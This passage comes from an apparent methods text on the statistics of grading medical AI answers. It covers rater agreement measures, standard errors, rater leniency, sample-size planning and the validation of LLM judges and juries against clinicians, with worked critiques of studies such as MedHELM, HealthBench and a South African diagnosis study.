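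For yes-or-no verdicts, the matching statistics are raw agreement, the share of answers marked correct, and how often a second rater confirms an "incorrect" verdict. If physicians remain right 90% of the time as a model improves, their raw agreement stays at 82% while kappa falls. If the better model's faults reduce their accuracy to 80%, raw agreement drops to 68%. This reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons like GDPval's, where raw agreement depends on how evenly matched the two sides are. Researchers would have to compare graders' agreement on each model with the agreement expected at its win rate. GDPval's design could support this analysis because three experts graded each of a model's three attempts at a task.

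On these measures, there is more evidence that agreement changes because of range restriction and ceiling effects than because faults become subtler. The radiologists' estimated disagreement was lowest for the highest-scoring model, and HealthBench's physicians disagreed least about the answers that met the most criteria. But both sets of ratings were close to their upper limit, where disagreement about subtle faults would be hardest to see.

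Researchers could test the subtle-fault explanation more directly by inserting the same errors, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning, into answers from a weak model and a strong one, then counting how many physicians notice each error. If physicians caught an error less often in the stronger model's answer, its fluent writing would be making the error harder to notice. If they caught it equally often in both, any extra difficulty in grading strong models would have to come from the kinds of error those models make.

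## When moderate agreement still gives a dependable ranking of models

An ICC describes how well raters' scores distinguish one answer from another, whereas most benchmarks compare the average quality of models' answers. An average over 100 answers can be precise even if each score in it is mostly noise, so a panel that agrees poorly on single answers can still rank models dependably. Whether it does depends on the number of questions, the size of the gaps between models, and which raters graded which model.

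### The standard error of a model's mean

Suppose that a model answers n questions and that k raters score each answer. An answer's average score can differ from the model's long-run average for two reasons. The answer may be better or worse than the model's usual standard, which contributes a variance of σ²(q). The raters' residual errors may also not have cancelled out, which contributes σ²(e)/k. Averaging over n answers divides the sum by n, so the standard error of the model's mean is

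SE = √{[σ²(q) + σ²(e)/k] / n}

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same expression for models that answer every question several times, with run-to-run variation in place of rater error. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger population. A different sample would have given a different average, so differences between answers add to the uncertainty, whereas an ICC counts them as signal.

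The formula leaves out leniency, which doesn't affect the gaps between models if the same raters grade all of them.

Take an answer variance of 0.16 and a residual variance of 0.48. The single-rater ICC is 0.16/0.64, or 0.25, which is poor on Koo and Li's scale. With 100 questions and three ratings per answer,

SE = √[(0.16 + 0.48/3) / 100] = 0.057

The standard error of the gap between two such models is √2 times as large, or 0.08. A gap of 0.3 points is then 3.8 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. The same ratings are much less useful for judging single answers, because the mean of three raters' scores for one answer has a reliability of only 0.50 and is typically off by 0.4 points.

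With one rating per answer, the standard error of the model's mean is √{[σ²(q) + σ²(e)] / n}, which depends only on n and the total variance of the scores. The ICC is the share of that total that is signal rather than error, so for a given total it doesn't affect the precision of the mean.

Two models usually answer the same questions, and Miller recommends analysing the difference in their scores on each question. If both tend to do badly on the same questions, some of the random error from the choice of questions cancels out. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the quality of the two models' answers would cut the standard error of the gap from 0.08 to 0.07.

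Professional translators' ratings show how much averaging can help. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from English. Three translators marked the errors in every system's version of each document. Riley and colleagues then used Kendall's tau to compare how pairs of translators ranked the systems. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation on which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

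| Rankings compared | English to German (15 systems) | English to Chinese (13 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| On a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Over all documents both translators rated | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The translators of Chinese agreed less than the translators of German on single documents but more on the overall ranking. Riley and colleagues conclude that the translators of Chinese shared a view of the systems' overall quality. The number of documents probably matters too, because each pair of translators shared about 90 documents for Chinese and only about 26 or 52 for German.

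### When each model has its own raters

Now suppose that raters differ in leniency, with a variance of 0.05. This is a standard deviation of 0.22 points, and counting it as error only lowers the single-rater ICC from 0.25 to 0.23. If the same three raters grade both models, it does no harm to the comparison. But if each model has its own three raters, the average leniency of each trio goes straight into that model's mean:

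SE = √[(0.16 + 0.48/3) / 100 + 0.05/3] = 0.14

The standard error of the gap rises to 0.20, so the same 0.3-point gap is now only 1.5 standard errors. The higher-scoring model may have been graded by more lenient doctors.

Adding questions barely helps, because the leniency term isn't divided by n. The gap is 1.6 standard errors with 1,000 questions and would not exceed 1.64 with an unlimited number. Reducing the error from leniency requires more raters.

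| Who grades the answers | Questions | SE of the gap | Gap of 0.3 points, in SEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same three raters for both models | 100 | 0.08 | 3.8 |
| Three raters picked at random for each answer from a large pool | 100 | 0.08 | 3.7 |
| Three separate raters for each model | 100 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Three separate raters for each model | 1,000 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Twenty separate raters for each model, three per answer | 100 | 0.11 | 2.8 |

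Randomly assigning raters to answers works almost as well as using the same raters for every model. Each model gets some scores from lenient raters and some from strict ones, so the effect of leniency on its average score is random and shrinks as the number of answers grows.

A team effectively gives each model its own panel whenever it grades a new model with its own doctors and compares the result with an older model's published score. An analyst who treats the 300 ratings as independent will miss the problem, because the calculated standard error of a model's mean will be about 0.05 instead of 0.14. A rater's scores form a cluster, as do answers to questions that share a reading passage, a case Miller describes. On one reading test, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large.

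### Who should rate what

The simplest safeguard is to have one rater grade every model's answer to a given question. The raters can then divide the questions among themselves, because a rater's leniency cancels out when the models are compared on the same question. Riley and colleagues call this pseudo-side-by-side, because the rater still scores one output at a time.

They tested it by drawing simulated studies from their ratings and measuring the stable ranking probability. This is the chance that every statistically significant difference found in one study points the same way in a second study of the same design. For German, pseudo-side-by-side grading roughly doubled this probability compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater equal numbers of outputs from every system, but from different documents, also helped a lot, but usually less. That method spreads a rater's general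 leniency evenly across systems, but it doesn't balance more specific preferences, such as a dislike of informal translations of news stories.

Standardising each rater's scores, by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the standard deviation, can partly correct for differences in how raters score after the grading is done. Riley and colleagues found that it helped most in simulated studies that had not followed their other recommendations. When raters grade different models, however, standardising can remove some of the real difference between the models, because a rater who happened to get the worst model will have a low average even without grading more harshly than the others.

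Shared raters don't cancel everything. A physician may be strict with one particular model, perhaps because its answers are long. Stanford AIMS Lab includes this in a formula for the error in comparing models, which in the notation used here is

error variance = σ²(q)/n + σ²(lm)/r + σ²(e)/(nr)

where r raters grade every answer and σ²(lm) is the variance of this model-specific leniency. Here σ²(q) covers only differences between answers that the models don't share, since a question that is hard for every model affects no comparison. Suppose that σ²(lm) is 0.01, a standard deviation of just 0.1 points. In the example with three shared raters, the gap of 0.3 points falls from 3.8 standard errors to 2.6. As with general leniency in separate panels, only more raters reduce this term.

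*VibeVideoBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that make videos by writing code, had three judging panels score the same 1,927 videos. The panels differed in overall strictness but ranked the nine systems almost identically (Kendall's W = 0.98). One panel was also especially harsh on weak systems. It scored GPT-5.6 Sol 0.67 points below the average of the other two panels, but Astra and Opus only 0.24 points below. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore trailed them by 0.43 points more on that panel's scores than on the other panels' average. The rankings stayed nearly the same because the strict panel mostly widened existing gaps, but such uneven strictness could decide the order of two nearly equal systems.

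### Trading questions against raters

A team with a fixed budget must choose between more questions and more ratings per answer. In the running example, 300 ratings per model give these standard errors:

- 0.046 for 300 questions rated once
- 0.057 for 100 questions rated three times
- 0.083 for 30 questions rated ten times

More questions reduce both parts of the error, while more ratings per answer reduce only the part that comes from the raters. Riley and colleagues saw this in practice when they found that studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with the same total number of ratings but two per translation and half as many documents. They warn that this may not hold for other tasks or for raters with less expertise.

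To plan a study, a researcher can turn the formula round. For a 90% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be 1.96 + 1.28, or 3.24, standard errors. With shared raters and no allowance for correlation between the models, the number of questions is

n = 3.24² × 2[σ²(q) + σ²(e)/k] / gap²

| True gap | Questions with three ratings per answer | Questions with one rating per answer |
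|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 75 | 150 |
| 0.2 points | 169 | 337 |
| 0.1 points | 673 | 1,345 |

Grading each question once requires twice as many questions as grading each one three times, but a third fewer ratings in total. Single ratings can't be used to calculate agreement, so a sensible compromise is to have a second and third rater grade a random subset. Writing good clinical questions also takes time, so repeated ratings can take less work overall.

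Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, whatever the raters do. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a similar rule for studies in which people choose the better of two answers. If the stronger model's true win rate is 50% plus δ, a study needs about 2.63/δ² judgments (3.24²/4 divided by δ²). A win rate of 56% requires about 731. A study with 500 judgments that finds no difference should therefore report that it was too small to detect such a gap, not that the models are equal. The paper's worked example takes its 56% from a pilot of 50 judgments, which gives a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The rule also assumes that judgments are independent, which is not the case if a few raters supply most of them.

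Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how ignoring raters' identities affects a significance test. In one dataset, 123 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated comparisons between an ideal model, whose labels came from the same pool of human ratings, and a worse one with some labels changed at random. They either picked raters afresh for each conversation or kept the same raters throughout. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when they picked raters afresh and 0.045 when they kept the same ones. In a second dataset, of social media comments rated in batches of 20, keeping the same raters increased the number of ratings needed for a significant result on accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

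Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, and they cite two other studies from 2026 that reached a similar conclusion. They seem to contradict Riley and colleagues because the two groups used ratings for different purposes. Several of Pandita and colleagues' measures test whether a model reproduces the spread of human opinion on each item, which a handful of ratings can't show. Measuring that spread is unnecessary for a benchmark that reports average scores. Even in Pandita and colleagues' results, one rating per item was the most efficient choice for accuracy on the social media comments.

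### Twelve clinicians and six systems

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues at the NYU Langone health system in New York. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that companies behind the clinical tools dispute the findings. The journal also released the reviewers' comments and the replies in a *Peer Review File* (Vishwanath et al., 2026), which contains unusually complete figures on agreement.

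The first version of the study had no human graders. After a reviewer objected, Vishwanath and colleagues added a test based on 100 anonymised queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital's own GPT system during ordinary work. Six systems answered them: three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), two clinical tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI), and Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

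Twelve US clinicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The researchers randomly assigned three clinicians to each answer, for a total of 1,800 gradings. Each clinician scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4 and flagged harmful or invented content.

| System | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
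| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

Every statistically significant difference was between a top-three system and a bottom-three system. The measures of agreement seem hard to reconcile with such a clear result, or even with one another.

| Measure | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.10 to 0.20 | scores for single answers |
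| Scores within one point | 89% to 95% | scores for single answers |
| PABAK | 0.55 to 0.83 | single answers, as acceptable (3 or 4) or unacceptable (1 or 2) |
| Kendall's W | 0.651 | rankings of the six systems |

An invented set of scores shows how the first three values can occur together. In this example, clinicians give a 4 to 52% of answers, a 3 to 37%, a 2 to 9% and a 1 to 2%. The average is 3.39, the same as the average of the six systems. If two clinicians assigned scores independently and at random in these proportions, they would still be within one point of each other 87% of the time, and PABAK would be 0.61. If they instead gave the same score for a shared reason on 15% of answers and scored independently on the rest, alpha would be 0.15, but agreement within one point would rise only to 89% and PABAK to 0.67.

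These values resemble the published ones. The percentages are high mostly because nearly all scores were 3s and 4s, so they are a poor measure of whether clinicians could identify the weaker answers. The low alpha shows that clinicians mostly could not. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an alpha of 0.15 for one clinician gives 0.35 for the mean of three, so even an answer's average score was a weak guide to its quality.

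Kendall's W is higher because it measures agreement on how the systems rank. Each clinician evidently contributed one ranking, since a W of 0.651 with 12 raters and six systems gives the published p-value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. If the clinicians shared the work evenly, each ranking was based on about 25 answers per system. This W implies an average correlation of about 0.62 between two clinicians' rankings. Random rankings by 12 clinicians would give a W of about 0.08.

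All 12 clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. This is roughly what we would expect from the invented scores, which have a variance of 0.54. Each clinician would compare about 75 answers from the general-purpose models with about 50 from the clinical tools, giving a standard error of 0.13 points for the difference. The actual difference in means was about 0.36 points, or 2.6 standard errors. If all the clinicians shared the same underlying preference, each would get the order right more than 99% of the time, and all 12 would do so about 95% of the time.

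The clinicians did not agree completely, though. If they had all ranked the three general-purpose models above the other three systems, W would have been at least 0.77. Some must have departed from that order, probably by placing Google's AI Overview higher.

The same invented scores also explain the two tiers. With an alpha of 0.15, the answers contribute about 0.08 to the total variance and the raters 0.46. For 100 questions with three ratings each, the standard error is 0.05 for a system's mean and 0.07 for the gap between two systems. The smallest gap between the tiers, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Google's AI Overview, was 0.25 points, or 3.7 standard errors. The largest gap within a tier was 0.10 points, or 1.5 standard errors. These figures are rough, but averaging the four criteria would probably make the real standard errors smaller.

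Reliability is much higher when the gradings are used to compare whole systems instead of single answers. The six systems' mean grades have a variance of 0.035, and sampling error accounts for only about 0.002 of it, so the reliability of the means is around 0.93. The same 1,800 gradings have a reliability of only 0.15 for comparing single answers.

Systems in the same tier may still differ in quality, even though the differences between them weren't statistically significant. If Gemini 3.1 Pro is really 0.08 points better than GPT-5.2, a study would need roughly 770 questions with three ratings each to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The ranking dependably separates the top three systems from the bottom three, but it doesn't establish the order within each group.

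Vishwanath and colleagues call their alpha of 0.10 to 0.20 "fair", but on Landis and Koch's scale for kappa, values from 0 to 0.20 are "slight" and "fair" starts at 0.21. The label doesn't affect the ranking, but it could mislead someone deciding how far to trust a clinician's score for one answer.

In the first round of review, the same reviewer had listed inter-rater reliability among the details missing for the automated scoring, in which language models graded answers to HealthBench questions. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that they had replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three models, and gave the clinicians' alpha, agreement within one point and PABAK. They gave no figure for how well the three models agreed with one another.

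In the second round, the reviewer asked for clarification of the "inter-rater reliability distinctions". The reply restated the clinicians' figures and pointed out that most disagreements were between adjacent scores. It did not mention W or explain that the results are compatible because alpha measures agreement about answers, while W measures agreement about systems.

### Stable rankings of 28 systems

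*Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* covers many more systems, 28 in all. Each system answered 100 patients' questions about their hospital stays, using excerpts from clinical notes. Each of the 2,800 answers was graded by three medical students from a pool of 26, on whether it answered the question, used the evidence in the notes, and used general medical knowledge.

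Fleiss' kappa was 0.347 for answering the question, 0.222 for using evidence and 0.159 for using general knowledge. All three students chose the same label for 40%, 66% and 45% of answers on these criteria, respectively. The researchers describe the kappa of 0.347 as "moderate", though it is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

The researchers ranked the systems by combining the labels in two ways. Pyramid converts the labels to numbers and adds them up. MACE is a statistical model that estimates how reliable each student is and infers the most likely true label for every answer. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.69 to 0.96 across the three criteria. On whether the answer addressed the question, tau was 0.94 when MACE used all three labels, 0.91 with two and 0.96 with one.

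The standard errors help to explain this stability. Scoring the labels for answering the question as 2 for yes, 1 for partially and 0 for no gives a variance of about 0.64. With 300 labels per system, the standard error of a system's mean would range from 0.05 points if the students did not agree at all to 0.08 points if they agreed perfectly. The error is larger with perfect agreement because a second and third identical label add no information.

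However, both rankings use the same ratings. If the students who graded one system were unusually generous, both methods would tend to rank that system too high. The comparison shows that the method of combining labels matters little and that one label per answer can reproduce most of the result from three. It doesn't show how a new panel would rank the systems. The researchers could test this by splitting the 26 students into two groups and ranking the systems from each group's grades.

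A high tau can also come mostly from easy comparisons. Riley and colleagues avoided it as their main measure because large differences between some systems dominated the result. The 28 systems ranged widely in quality, with overall scores on automated measures from 23.8% to 48.5%. Tau could be 0.94 across all of them even if the order of the best five were fairly arbitrary.

In the study, the systems' scores were closer together on easy cases than on hard ones. Replacing easy questions with hard ones could therefore separate the systems better without extra grading, provided that the hard questions still represent what patients ask.

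### Estimating rater effects together with model differences

When different raters grade different answers, a regression can adjust the models' average scores for the raters' leniency. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's comparison of two models on the same questions to any number of models. Its general form is a mixed-effects model, which estimates an average for each language model and a random shift for each cluster of related scores. A cluster can be a group of questions, and the same method works if each rater's scores form a cluster.

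Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a fuller framework at the UK AI Security Institute. They designed it mainly for checking automated graders, but it handles human raters in the same way. Each score comes from a position on a hidden continuous scale:

φ = β₀ + β(grader) + β(model)

The first term is the overall average, the second is the grader's leniency, and the third is the quality of the language model that wrote the answer. Cut points divide the hidden scale into the scores that graders actually use. The probability that the score is j or lower is

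P(score ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(cⱼ − φ))

where cⱼ is the cut point between j and j + 1. The data determine the cut points, so the step from 3 to 4 needn't be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. That is useful when nearly all scores are 3s and 4s, as in the *Nature Medicine* study.

The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect as well as a best estimate. In the hierarchical version, each grader's leniency comes from a distribution shared by similar graders. The estimate for a physician who scored only ten answers therefore stays close to the group's average unless those scores are strong evidence of a difference. Researchers can also add a term for each combination of grader and question, or for each combination of grader and language model to find graders who favour one model.

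Dubois and colleagues also use the fitted model to explain low agreement. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, but it rose substantially when they simulated the scores again without the graders' differences in leniency. The graders had disagreed mainly about how high to score, and much less about which answers deserved higher scores. All the data were simulated, so the example shows what the method can detect, not how often real graders behave this way. Applying the same analysis to the 1,800 clinician gradings would show how much of the low alpha came from differences in leniency and how much from different opinions of the same answers.

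Stanford AIMS Lab describes a variant in which each rater has separate cut points. A physician who almost never awards the top score then has a high final cut point, so the regression separates that habit from a low opinion of the answers. This variant requires estimating more quantities from the same scores. The textbook recommends judging such additions by whether they change the conclusion, for example the ranking, and not only by whether they fit the data better.

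If each model has its own raters, regression can't separate differences between the models from differences between the raters. Suppose three strict physicians graded only model A and three lenient ones graded only model B. Either the panels or the models could account for a difference in scores. A hierarchical model can use the spread within each trio to estimate how much physicians tend to differ, and widen the uncertainty accordingly, but it can't establish which explanation is right. That requires some raters to grade both models, or each panel to grade some of the same answers.

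Vishwanath and colleagues used a regression of this type, with cut points and a separate leniency term for each of the 12 clinicians. According to their replies, the model had no term for individual clinicians favouring particular systems, so its p-values don't fully show whether other clinicians would prefer the same systems. A cruder test, which counts each clinician as one observation, does address this. If clinicians in general were equally likely to prefer the general-purpose models or the clinical tools, the chance of all 12 leaning the same way would be 1 in 2,048.

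## Checking automated graders against experts who disagree

Clinicians' time is expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers. Researchers call such a grader an LLM judge, or an LLM jury when they combine several models. To validate it, they measure how closely its scores match clinicians' scores on the same sample of answers. A poor match may mean that the judge is bad or that the clinicians' scores are too noisy for any grader to match well.

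### The limit that noisy scores impose

Imagine a perfect judge that gives each answer its true quality, qᵢ. One expert's score is that quality plus an error. The error is unrelated to quality, so the covariance between the judge's scores and the expert's is simply σ²(q). Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

σ²(q) / [σ(q) × √(σ²(q) + σ²(err))] = √R

where R is the reliability of the expert's score. Even a perfect judge therefore correlates with an expert only up to the square root of that expert's reliability. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. For an imperfect judge, the formula is

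observed correlation = true correlation × √(R(judge) × R(expert))

If one expert's score has a reliability of 0.43, an automated grader's correlation with that score can be at most √0.43, or about 0.66. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of three such experts' scores has a reliability of 0.69, which raises the limit to 0.83. With ten experts, the limit is 0.94.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse. A judge that correlates at 0.50 with one of these experts would correlate at about 0.76 (0.50/0.66) with true quality. But this correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate, and it assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts'. A judge given an expert's reasoning may repeat the expert's mistakes, and its correlation with that expert can then exceed the limit.

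Scores from two of these experts correlate at only 0.43 because both sets contain error. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.43 with a single expert's is therefore about as good as another expert. If researchers compare the judge with the mean of three experts, it needs a higher correlation to match an expert, because a fourth expert's scores would correlate with that mean at √(0.43 × 0.69), or 0.55.

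### MedHELM's jury and its clinicians

In a preprint, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced MedHELM, a medical benchmark of 35 tests, 13 of which require free-text answers. A jury of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, graded those answers. Each model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score was the mean of the nine ratings.

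To validate the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers on the same three criteria, with at least two clinicians per answer. Thirty-one answers came from ACI-Bench, in which models write clinical notes, and 25 from MEDIQA, in which they answer patients' questions. The ICC was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians.

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the version published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the same two figures. The collection had grown to 37 tests by then, but the validation still covered the same two. The preprint calls 0.47 "good" agreement, while the published version says it "may appear modest". Both versions argue that the jury can save clinicians' time because it agreed with clinicians more than they agreed with each other.

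The preprint reports ICC(3,k) with k = 2. The jury's figure compares the jury's mean score with the clinicians' mean score, while the clinicians' figure of 0.43 is an average over pairs of individual clinicians. Some pairs may have had as few as two answers in common. The researchers standardised each rater's scores before calculating both figures, which removes differences in leniency. The result measures consistency, although they describe it as absolute agreement, and it would be the same if the jury scored every answer a point too high.

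MedHELM's 0.43 is the reliability of two clinicians' average score, because k is 2. Inverting the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.27 for one clinician. MedHELM's clinicians therefore agreed less than 0.43 suggests, and less than HealthBench's physicians, whose single judgments had an estimated reliability of 0.38.

The comparison of 0.47 with 0.43 also favours the jury, because the jury's scores were compared with an average of clinicians' scores, while each clinician's scores were compared with those of just one colleague. The attenuation formula estimates how well a clinician would have agreed with the mean of two others. For all 56 answers, the expected correlation is √(0.27 × 0.43), or 0.34, which corresponds to an ICC(3,2) of 0.51.

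| Answers | Jury and clinicians' mean | Two clinicians | One clinician and the mean of two others (estimate) | Perfect judge and the mean of two clinicians (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Clinical notes | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Patients' questions | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

On this fairer comparison, the jury did slightly worse than a clinician overall. It did about as well on patients' questions and noticeably worse on clinical notes, but there were so few answers that even the gap on clinical notes could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the jury's overall ICC runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the jury could be much worse than a clinician or somewhat better.

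The same argument would also justify replacing doctors with much cruder graders, which few people would accept. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, had an ICC of 0.44 with the clinicians, which is also above 0.43. It did better than the jury on patients' questions (0.67), and ROUGE-L, which looks for matching sequences of words, did better than the jury on clinical notes (0.45).

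For the published version, the researchers tried seven three-model juries. The juries' scores had average correlations above 0.85, and on 12 of 13 datasets all seven picked the same best and worst models. The researchers take this as evidence that the jury's effectiveness doesn't depend on which models are on it. The agreement shows that the scores are repeatable, but models that share a mistake, such as overrating confident prose, will also agree with one another. All three jurors were among the nine models that MedHELM ranked, and the validation didn't test whether they favoured their own answers.

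### HealthBench's grader

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians and reports a macro F1 of 0.709. For a given verdict, such as "met", F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians shared with the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader reproduced. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one.

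No grader could have reached a macro F1 of 1, because the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, often when the question left out information. GPT-4.1 gives one verdict per case, so when two physicians disagree, it must contradict one of them. Any grader could therefore have matched at most about 89% of the physicians' judgments.

The corresponding limit on macro F1 follows from the split rate and the share of judgments that were "met", which was 77%. If every case had two physicians, both would have said "met" in about 66% of cases and "not met" in about 12%.

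| Grader | Macro F1 against physicians' judgments |
|---|---|
| Random verdicts, 77% of them "met" | 0.50 |
| Another physician | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 (published) | 0.71 |
| A grader that is right whenever both physicians agree | 0.80 to 0.86 |

The range in the last row depends on how the grader votes when the physicians split. Its score is highest if it votes "not met" in all of those cases, because that is the rarer verdict. All the figures except GPT-4.1's are estimates that pool the 34 criteria, and calculating F1 separately for each criterion would change them.

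GPT-4.1 therefore performed about as well as one more physician would have. This fits the original paper, in which GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician on five of seven themes. A better grader could have scored higher, but only up to about 0.86. A newer grader that scored 0.80 would be close to that limit, although 0.80 looks mediocre on a scale that runs to 1.

### A jury for 300 hospital cases

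In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) gave a jury a more demanding test with real patients' records from South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases, first separately and then together, and agreed on a diagnosis for each. They then compared 330 other diagnoses of the same cases, 300 by language models and 30 by the doctors on the ward, with their own. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for the diagnosis, the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions the doctor should consider at admission), the clinical reasoning and the patient's safety.

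The jury consisted of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. It used the original panels' own diagnoses and reasoning as an answer key to score the same diagnoses those panels had scored. A second set of expert panels re-scored 30 of them using the same key, which gives a human standard for comparison. The table shows each grader's rank correlation with the original panels.

| Score | Jury | Second panels (95% interval) | Jury's average shortfall, in points |
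|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 (0.07 to 0.67) | 0.9 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.52 | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.49) | 1.3 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 (−0.11 to 0.61) | 1.0 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 (−0.09 to 0.59) | 0.9 |

The jury's ranking of the diagnoses matched the original panels' ranking more closely than the second panels' ranking did. This comparison is fairer than MedHELM's because the jury and the second panels were both compared with the original panels and had the same information. On the 30 diagnoses that both scored, the jury still had the higher rank correlation on all four scores. The advantage was clear for clinical reasoning, where it appeared in 99.7% of random resamples of the data, but not for the diagnosis itself, where it appeared in 76%.

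Some of the jury's correlations are suspiciously high. If the true reliability of a panel's diagnosis score were 0.40, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.63 with it, yet the jury reached 0.68. The jury also exceeded the limits for differential diagnosis and reasoning. The most likely explanation is that 30 diagnoses are too few to measure reliability well, and the panels were more reliable than estimated. In that case, the jury's lead over human experts is smaller than it looks.

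Rouillard and colleagues also had each juror model score three cases 30 times. The standard deviations of the repeated scores averaged between 0.10 and 0.54 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.97 for the human panels. However, the human figures compare two different panels, so they include disagreement between graders, which repeated scores from a single model cannot include.

#### Dangerous diagnoses that the jury missed

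An average correlation can hide a few serious mistakes. Rouillard and colleagues therefore examined the diagnoses that the original panel had scored 1 or 2 for safety, and counted a severe-risk error whenever another grader's safety score was at least three points higher. The jury made this error in 4.2% of these diagnoses and the second panels in 16.7%. They estimated a 96.3% probability that the jury's true error rate is lower than the second panels'.

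The percentages are consistent with 4 errors among about 95 dangerous diagnoses for the jury, and 2 among 12 for the second panels. Two errors in 12 are compatible with a true human error rate from about 2% to 48%.

The jury was also stricter than the panels, with safety scores almost a point lower on average. A strict grader misses fewer dangerous diagnoses but raises more false alarms. For example, a grader that gave every diagnosis a 1 would make no severe-risk errors. A full comparison would therefore also count the safe diagnoses that each grader called dangerous.

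Combining three models into a jury gave little protection against severe-risk errors, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. At least one model made such an error on eight diagnoses, and a majority did on five of these. The jury's error rate was 4.2%, no better than the 3.2% for o3 alone. Disagreement among the models would therefore be an unreliable warning sign.

The individual cases show that the jury didn't cause some of the errors. In one, the panel gave a low safety score because it mistakenly thought a diagnosis of tuberculosis was missing. In another, the panel was worried about how doctors would treat a stroke in a young patient, but the jury's input didn't include the patient's age. A third case looks like a real failure by the jury, whose score mainly reflected the correct final diagnosis and not the danger of a wrong differential diagnosis at admission.

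#### Correcting the jury's strictness

Rouillard and colleagues corrected the jury's low scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that converts each jury score into the typical corresponding panel score and never falls as the jury score rises. They fitted a curve for each juror and each type of score, then tested the curves on diagnoses they had left out of the fitting.

Calibration removed the average shortfall and reduced the typical error for diagnosis scores from 1.4 points to 1.0. Weighted kappa penalises differences in level, so it rose from 0.44 to 0.54. The rank correlation hardly changed (0.68 before and 0.67 after), as expected of a method that mostly preserves the order of the scores. For the same reason, calibration made little difference to rankings. The jury and the panels ranked the eight leading sources of diagnoses similarly before calibration (Kendall's tau of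 0.78), and tau rose only to 0.82 afterwards.

After calibration, the jury matched or beat the second panels on nearly every measure. But the second panels' scores were not calibrated, although they too averaged 0.1 to 0.7 points lower than the original panels' scores. The published severe-risk rates were also measured before the jury was calibrated. Raising its safety scores by almost a point could make it miss more dangerous diagnoses, so a hospital that wanted to use the calibrated jury would need to measure those rates again.

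Rouillard and colleagues conclude that a calibrated jury is a trustworthy proxy for expert clinicians and call for tests in other settings. Their results support this conclusion most strongly for ranking models when experts have already written a detailed answer key. They also cite a study in Rwanda in which the best LLM judges matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria and did worse on text in Kinyarwanda.

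### Physician-level agreement, but few abstentions

The German study by Philipp and colleagues avoids the unfair comparison in MedHELM. To set a standard for LLM judges, they compared each physician's verdicts with the majority verdict of the others, instead of using the physicians' average kappa with one another (0.61). The average kappa with the majority was 0.709 in an earlier version of their paper. The physicians and answers were the same, so the increase comes entirely from comparing each physician with a consensus instead of with one noisy colleague.

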